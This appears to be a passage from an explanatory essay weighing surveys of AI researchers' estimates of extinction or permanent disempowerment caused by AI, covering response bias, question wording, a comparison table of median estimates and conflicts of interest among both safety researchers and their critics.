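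Both surveys may have attracted unusual respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and analysed answers from 4.3% of them. The 7.6% response rate they report counts everyone who started the survey. They offered the survey only in English. Grace's team heard from about 15% of the people they contacted. They paid respondents, and their invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress".

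Grace works at AI Impacts, a research group that focuses on existential risk. Some researchers knew this or disliked the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, read the questions and refused to answer. He thought many of them were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that about 95% of people who answered one question finished the survey. Those who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so that figure can't have come only from enthusiasts for the subject.

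Her answer about people like Dietterich is less complete. She mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of the people who didn't respond stayed away because of their opinions. She doubts the share was that high and says the effect would be small anyway. But 10% of the people who didn't respond is more than half the number who did. The median would have fallen below 5% if all of them had answered and put the risk near zero, though it would hardly have moved if they had answered at the same rate as everyone else.

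The wording of the questions also made a big difference. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but those asked about every occupation instead gave a date of 2116. Grace and colleagues report this and call the answers educated guesses. The same people's 5% estimate is therefore good evidence that many of them take the danger seriously, but poor evidence that the true chance is closer to 5% than to 1% or 20%.

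Other groups have given a much wider range of answers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 exercise by Karger and colleagues that included superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered a slightly reworded version of one of Grace's questions.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
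|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 15 existential risk experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or a permanent loss of power caused by AI | 5–10% |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or a permanent loss of power before 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at Harvard, before the event | Extinction or a permanent loss of power caused by AI | 40–60% |

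The questions differ, and some of the gap may come from how much AI improved between 2022 and 2026. But who chose to take part clearly matters. The Harvard audience was more worried than the field's leaders, probably because people who come to such an event are already interested in the danger.

Knowledge of the subject could explain some of the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with ideas from AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. The paper treats this as a gap in their knowledge. But people who already worry about catastrophe are more likely to read about it, so the same pattern would appear even if the reading changed nobody's mind. Researchers could learn more by giving sceptics the best arguments on both sides and asking them again some months later how concerned they are.

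### Do the critics pass the same tests?

Critics of the field also have funders and careers. Gebru's institute, DAIR, opened in 2021 with money from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, among others. Those two foundations want research on jobs and democracy, and they can shape a field by choosing which work to fund, just as Coefficient can. Opponents of regulation often have a more direct interest. Investors in AI companies could lose money if the field's proposals become law, while a scholar of algorithmic bias mainly risks losing attention and grants.

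None of this shows that the critics are wrong, just as Coefficient's money doesn't show that its grantees are wrong. Anyone can check Weiss-Blatt's totals for AI safety funding against public grant records. Readers have to rely much more on a critic's judgement for claims that a movement is a cult or that a letter was part of a secret plan.

Both survey teams also had an interest in their results. AI Impacts' focus on existential risk gives it a reason to publicise high estimates. O'Donovan and colleagues began with an interest in making AI research more democratic, and they criticise the prominence of extinction in public debate. Grace says her team has little reason to please funders because money for this kind of survey has been easy to find. This reasonably answers the suspicion that she adjusts her results. It doesn't rule out selection by funders, since money would also be easy to find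 if they especially liked surveys that ask about extinction.

Each team also published a finding that went against its leanings or expectations. Such findings deserve extra weight because bias is less likely to explain them. Grace and colleagues reported that the share of researchers who saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. O'Donovan and colleagues expected researchers and the public to hold markedly different opinions, but found that they largely agreed about AI's harms.

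Some criticism is not evidence of bias because no finding could count against it. If a critic treats an evaluator's praise for Anthropic as proof of capture, and its complaints about Anthropic as a trick to look independent, the critic would make the same accusation whatever the evaluator published. When a critic has investigated several institutes and cleared some of them, the criticism of the others is much more informative.
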